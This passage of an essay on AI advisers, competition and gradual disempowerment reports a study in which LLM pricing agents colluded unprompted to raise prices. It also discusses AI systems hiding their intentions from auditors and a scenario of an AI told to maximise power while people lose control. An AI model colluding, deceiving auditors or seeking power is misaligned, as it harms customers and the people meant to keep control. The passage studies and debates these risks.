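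AI agents can also limit competition at customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told AI agents to set prices for competing firms and earn as much as possible in the long run. Although nobody had told them to collude, the agents soon charged more than competitive prices, which spared their owners a price war but left customers paying more.

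Advisers would also speed up copying. In the racing game, universal restraint was safe from a loss of confidence only if commitments lasted more than about ten years. If AI cut the time firms need to change course from fifteen years to five, a rumor that everyone was about to race could become self-fulfilling. But faster change would also make it easier for widespread restraint to become universal, so better advice doesn't settle whether firms will race or hold back.

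It is also unclear whether AI will make promises easier to check. Some writers expect AI systems to prove their intentions to one another by sharing their code. Assadi answers that systems like today's may understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains, and that future technology may favor deception over openness. A company with a skilled AI auditor may face a rival whose AI is equally skilled at hiding things.

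### Unequal advisers

Companies and governments would have AI advisers too. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which individuals now hold 60 percent of the power to shape events, and companies and states hold 20 percent each. If everyone gets a loyal AI, the larger organizations can afford more computing power and so get better ones.

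Kulveit thinks AI would add to the advantage rich companies already get from hiring better lawyers. A company today relies on human thinking, so someone suing it faces, at worst, the cleverest person it employs. That limit disappears when the company can buy a much stronger AI than its opponent can. Companies also lose a lot when information passes between employees, and AI would remove much of that loss. Even if the law gave everyone equally good systems, a company's many systems would share one goal, while those of a million citizens would each serve a different person.

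He admits that nobody knows how much the difference in ability would matter. His research group tried to measure it by having AI systems bargain with each other, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of money. He also thinks advisers are worth having, because otherwise only companies and states would have them.

The online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* centered on a similar question about how much a small disadvantage matters. One participant imagined two teams of people and AI systems, of which only the more powerful survives each week. One team tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. He expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. A critic asked why both teams could not survive.

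If the condition reduces the careful team's power by 1 percent a week, the team is gone after one week if only one team can survive. If both can survive, it still has 59 percent as much power as its rival after a year, though it keeps falling behind. The participants also disagreed about how much power the condition would take away. The defender of the paper thought that stopping to consult people would be ruinous when AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds. The critic replied that owners could let loyal AI make every decision, as long as people decided how to spend the profits.

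Another participant doubted that accurate warnings would be enough, since governments have done too little about climate change despite decades of detailed scientific reports. The critic expected people to keep power but worried that a few of them might seize most of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar position. It argues that the economic part of the argument is unconvincing as stated, and that the versions in which AI is partly misaligned or a few people end up with the power are more convincing.

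Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state that works to keep its citizens powerful. It would have to be strong enough to restrain companies with better AI than its citizens have, without using that strength against the citizens. It would also compete with other states, including some that had stopped spending anything on their people.
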